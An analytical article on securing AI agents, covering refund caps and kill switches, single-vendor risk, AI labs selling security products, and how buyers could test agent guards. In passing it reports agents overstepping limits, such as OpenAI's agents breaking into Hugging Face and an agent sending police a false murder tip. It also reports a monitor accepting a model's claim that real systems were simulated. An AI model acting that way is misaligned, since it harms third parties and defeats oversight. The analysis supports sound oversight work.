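A person has to use the switch. If the shop's agent sends a refund every two seconds and the manager takes five minutes to respond, 150 refunds will have gone out. A limit of 20 refunds a day in the payment service would stop the refunds after 40 seconds, without any switch. CrowdStrike's own figures suggest that people are often too slow. Villamil reports that, according to the company, criminals take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they break into to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

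Kerravala's stricter standard for a combined product requires a detection on a laptop to trigger a block on the network without human involvement. That would solve the speed problem, but a wrong decision would take effect on the device and the network at once. CrowdStrike's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, presents the human decision as an advantage because a person can stop one agent and leave the rest running.

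Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. If the manager shuts it down after seven of the 14 refunds, the shop needs a record of which customers have their money before anyone restarts the agent.

### The case for separate suppliers

People who argue against relying on one supplier usually cite CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. It caused worldwide disruption even though the company had only 18% of the world market for device protection, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). If a supplier also carries its customers' network traffic, a fault could cut off even the computers that its device software had left running.

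Suppose a shop uses one security product for its devices and another for its network, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the products come from separate suppliers and fail independently, at least one is down on about two days in 1,000, but both are down on only one day in a million. If one supplier runs both from a shared system, and every failure affects both, they are down together on one day in 1,000. The shop would then have about half as many days with a failure, but on each of them it would have no protection or no working computers.

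Separate suppliers may be less independent than they appear. OpenAI's partner page lists CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among the companies that use its models, mostly to investigate risks and suggest fixes. A customer who switches from CrowdStrike to SentinelOne may therefore still depend on OpenAI for some of this work. An error in a shared model could mislead both suppliers in the same way.

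Besides the risk of outages, relying on one supplier means that a single wrong judgement can affect several products. If the shop's device and network products share a policy engine that wrongly classifies a new AI service as safe, both will let data through to it. Products from two suppliers might classify the service differently, which would annoy the manager but could also reveal the mistake.

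Most of the people who argue against relying on a single security vendor have something to sell. CRN's *SentinelOne CEO* quotes Tomer Weingarten, who runs SentinelOne, a direct competitor of CrowdStrike, on the "systemic risks of single-vendor concentration". Zscaler noted increased interest after the outage, according to Constellation Research's *Enterprise security customers conundrum*. Two years later, it agreed to become part of CrowdStrike. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Your EDR Strategy Needs a Backup Plan* (2026) uses a commissioned survey of 400 technology and security managers to argue against relying on one supplier for device protection, although the company's chief executive has long urged customers to have fewer suppliers.

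Customers' behavior is better evidence. Axios' *CrowdStrike customers delay, scrutinize deals after global IT outage* (2024) reports that some customers paused their dealings with CrowdStrike, and that more contracts needed approval from a chief executive or a board. Buyers evidently took the risk seriously for a while. But CrowdStrike recovered well enough to make the largest purchase in its industry, so the outage did not drive customers away permanently.

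*Vendor concentration is the risk nobody underwrites*, from Anomali, another security seller, points out that a company can bring its data and alerts together in one place without letting any supplier own a part that the company couldn't replace. The shop, for example, could see all its alarms on one screen while keeping its own copy of the logs and having the payment service enforce a refund cap. If the security supplier failed, the cap would still hold and the shop could still find out what its agent had done.

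### Laboratories as suppliers, partners and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to security companies, work with them on joint projects and sell products that compete with theirs. OpenAI's partner page gives examples of how security companies use its models. Proofpoint's security agent uses them to investigate alerts and recommend next steps, while people control the response. Zscaler uses them to reconstruct attacks and guide fixes that a person has to approve.

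Competition so far is mainly over finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI sells Codex Security for this purpose, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. In May, Gartner analyst John Watts told CIO Dive that OpenAI's Daybreak programme competes most directly with products that check applications and settings for weaknesses. He expected Daybreak to complement those products more than replace them, because companies still have to test patches, install them and reverse the ones that break something.

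Anthropic and OpenAI both see cybersecurity as a business opportunity. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies need before they sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) reports that the filing names cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity. It describes how Claude Security examines customers' code, sorts possible flaws and helps write repairs. EconoTimes also cites a report in The Economist that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects a "huge business" in cybersecurity within two years.

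The filing also warns that a model's ability to find weaknesses can help people exploit them, a danger that creates some of this demand. According to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic also thinks its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks this is.

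OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. These organisations have little money for security, and many people depend on them. OpenAI sets the price of the access it subsidises, so providing it may cost the company much less than $1 billion. Recipients who build their work around Daybreak may also end up paying for it after the six months. Forrester's Jeff Pollard told CIO Dive that AI companies need people to buy subscriptions and use their models, and that security products are one way to attract those customers.

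Outsiders have checked results from this work. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, AI models and human experts reviewed 65 open-source projects, reported 1,885 issues and wrote 661 patches. The projects' maintainers had accepted 458 of those patches (69%). Their acceptance is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own count of issues, because they don't work for OpenAI and have to maintain the patched code. Three-quarters of the issues had not yet led to an accepted patch, although some may have been false or still waiting for review.

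In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

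When Anthropic (2026) announced a broader security programme, the Cyber Mission, in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them, and the new programme's free scanner for open-source projects could make the imbalance worse. EconoTimes notes that nobody checks or sorts the scanner's reports before they go out, and that Anthropic warns some may be wrong, so maintainers have to find out which ones are.

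### Who gets the strongest models

A security company with early access to a strong model can find flaws that its competitors can't yet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the first organisations given access to Mythos. Anthropic announced the project with roughly 50 partners on 7 April and opened it to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, so the first group had an eight-week lead in a year when new models appeared every few months.

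The safety argument for restricting access is strong. A model that finds 10,000 serious flaws for defenders could find them for criminals too, and large technology companies can protect the most people by fixing their products first. But restricting access also gives a commercial advantage to the companies that have it. A small company that sells code testing may lose customers to a Glasswing partner even if its staff are better.

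The laboratory that grants access may also compete with the company that applies for it. According to OpenAI's partner page, applying doesn't guarantee a place in the programme or access to a model. If OpenAI turned down a company whose product competed with Codex Security, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the reason was safety or business. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help.

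Large security companies are trying to depend less on the AI laboratories. CrowdStrike has opened its own laboratory to train security models on its attack data, and sells them as SafeMind. Palo Alto Networks plans to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, which trains open-weight models, according to *CrowdStrike-Zscaler Deal Is A ‘Defining Moment’ For Cybersecurity Market* (Alspach, 2026). Palo Alto had already spent $25 billion on CyberArk, whose products control logins. Small companies can't afford such purchases, so restricted models probably push the market further towards a few large suppliers.

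### When one company sells the agent and its guard

Anthropic sells Claude Code and the classifier that decides which of Claude Code's actions may go ahead. This arrangement has advantages. A laboratory can retrain the model when it finds a problem, has access to reasoning that it may not show to customers, and knows how the model behaved in thousands of tests. An outside security company has to work from the agent's actions.

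When a company makes both an agent and the guard that checks its actions, it earns money from the agent, but every action the guard blocks makes the agent less useful. The company has to choose how many dangerous actions to let through in exchange for fewer interruptions, and customers rarely find out how it chose. Anthropic publishes error rates for its classifier, which is more than most sellers disclose.

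A guard built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's offline monitor, for example, accepted Claude Mythos 5's description of real systems as simulated. A guard from another company could fail in the same way if it runs on a Claude model and receives the same text.

Privacy protections can also make a product's monitoring harder to check. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse while Anthropic retains none of the customer's data. Companies with confidential records will welcome that, but if the customer doesn't keep its own log, nobody can check later whether the monitor was right.

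Security companies have the same conflict. CrowdStrike's website (2026) lists both Charlotte AI, its AI for security work, and Falcon Guardian, its software to police AI agents. Falcon Guardian would have to apply the same scrutiny to CrowdStrike's agents as to anyone else's. In another new CrowdStrike service, a company model looks for a way to attack a customer's systems, CrowdStrike proposes fixes, and the same model attacks again to confirm that the fixes worked. Repeating the attack is good practice, but if the model missed a method of attack the first time, it will probably miss it again.

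Security vendors also gain when customers are frightened. On the call that announced the Zscaler deal, Chaudhry called agents "far more dangerous than humans." He may be right about some agents, but the shop shouldn't rely on either company to estimate how much protection it needs.

### Does competition make agents safer?

Competition among developers favours agents that can do more without asking. Anthropic, for example, released the more usable version of Mythos 5 and later regretted the decision. An agent with 50 connectors also looks better in a comparison than one with five, though the extra 45 are mostly a liability for a company that needs only three.

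There is also demand for limits on agents. Sentonas told Villamil that entire boards of directors had visited CrowdStrike to ask what to do about AI, and that the head of a large bank wanted to know if its security team was doing enough. Kurtz advertised Falcon Observe by asking what a company would tell a regulator who asked what an agent had done. CrowdStrike has also announced a product that learns how each agent and its user normally behave and flags unusual behavior, even when the agent breaks no rule. For example, it might flag a refund for a whole tea set if the shop's agent had only refunded single items before.

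Resellers expect customers to gain. Justin Tibbs of Presidio told Alspach that the Zscaler deal would push other suppliers towards large acquisitions of their own, and Cesar Enciso of Evotek said the pressure would lead them to innovate. Presidio and Evotek earn money when customers buy and install new products.

Competition works best on qualities that buyers can observe before they pay. A buyer can watch a demonstration of a kill switch but can't observe how many dangerous actions a product will miss next year. A seller that spends on a better demonstration may therefore win against one that spends on reducing misses.

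The market also does little to protect people who aren't buying the products. Neither the Philadelphia police, who received the false murder tip, nor Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, was a customer in these incidents. A company that buys protection will care most about its own data and money. Others have to rely on the law, or on the developers' conscience or fear of bad publicity.

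Outside audits could create steadier demand for records and controls. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor will need to know which agents a company runs, what each may do and who approved it, so companies that sell inventory and logging tools should benefit.

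The commitments are weaker than an audit of a company's accounts. They are voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start work, so they will begin without agreed standards to check against. The agreement covers six companies that develop AI or make chips for it, but not the shop, the supplier of its support agent or the security companies that promise to protect both.

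### Which claims have outsiders tested?

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler's filters add less than 80 milliseconds to a request | Fiddler | The figure is the company's own |
| Dreadnode uses over 100 attack methods | Dreadnode and CrowdStrike | A count doesn't show how many flaws the methods find |
| The AI Kill Switch stops an agent and keeps it from restarting | CrowdStrike | The description is the company's own |
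| Claude Code's classifier misses 17% of real cases of overreach | Anthropic | An outside test with ambiguous tasks found 81% |
| OpenAI's models find real flaws in software | OpenAI | Maintainers accepted 458 patches; Wiz separately found the same flaws in PHP |

The claims about finding flaws have the best support, because others can confirm a flaw in public code. For example, a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security company Wiz independently found and reported the same flaw, which confirms that it was real but also suggests that OpenAI's model wasn't the only way to find it.

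Claims about stopping live agents are harder to check because a tester needs the product, a realistic company network and an agent set up to misbehave. Another supplier's figures could change as much on a new set of tasks as Claude Code's did. Academic researchers have tried several guards for agents on shared tests such as AgentDojo, but most of those guards were their own prototypes. A public test that ran the same attacks against sellers' products would help buyers more than another list of features.

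### What a buyer could measure

The shop could run its own trial with a test mailbox and the payment service's test mode, without needing to understand how the product works inside.

| Question | Trial |
|---|---|
| Does it find every agent? | Start ten agents in different places and count how many appear in the list |
| What does it miss? | Have an agent attempt 100 forbidden actions, such as refunds over the limit |
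| How often does it stop proper work? | Run 1,000 ordinary requests and count the interruptions |
| How fast does it stop an agent? | Count the refunds that go out between the first forbidden action and the last |
| What happens when it fails? | Switch it off and check whether the agents stop or continue without protection |
| Can the shop leave? | Export the logs and read them without the supplier's software |

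If a security product catches all 100 forbidden actions in a shop's trial, the shop can be fairly confident only that the product misses fewer than about 3% of actions of the kind it tried. A product that misses 3% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An attacker who studies the product will also look for kinds of forbidden action that the trial didn't include.

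The refund job takes about 30 tool calls, so a filter that adds 80 milliseconds to each would add about 2.4 seconds in total. Nobody at the shop would notice, but a security agent that has 27 seconds to respond might have to account for the delay.

A shop that already has one product should measure how much a second would add. Suppose product A catches 80 of the 100 forbidden actions and product B catches 70. If both catch the same 65, together they catch 85, and B adds only five. If the overlap is 55, they catch 95, and B adds 15. Neither seller can calculate this gain from tests of its own product alone, because it depends on what the other product misses. The shop can also use the combined total to judge a merged product, which should catch at least as many of the 100 actions.
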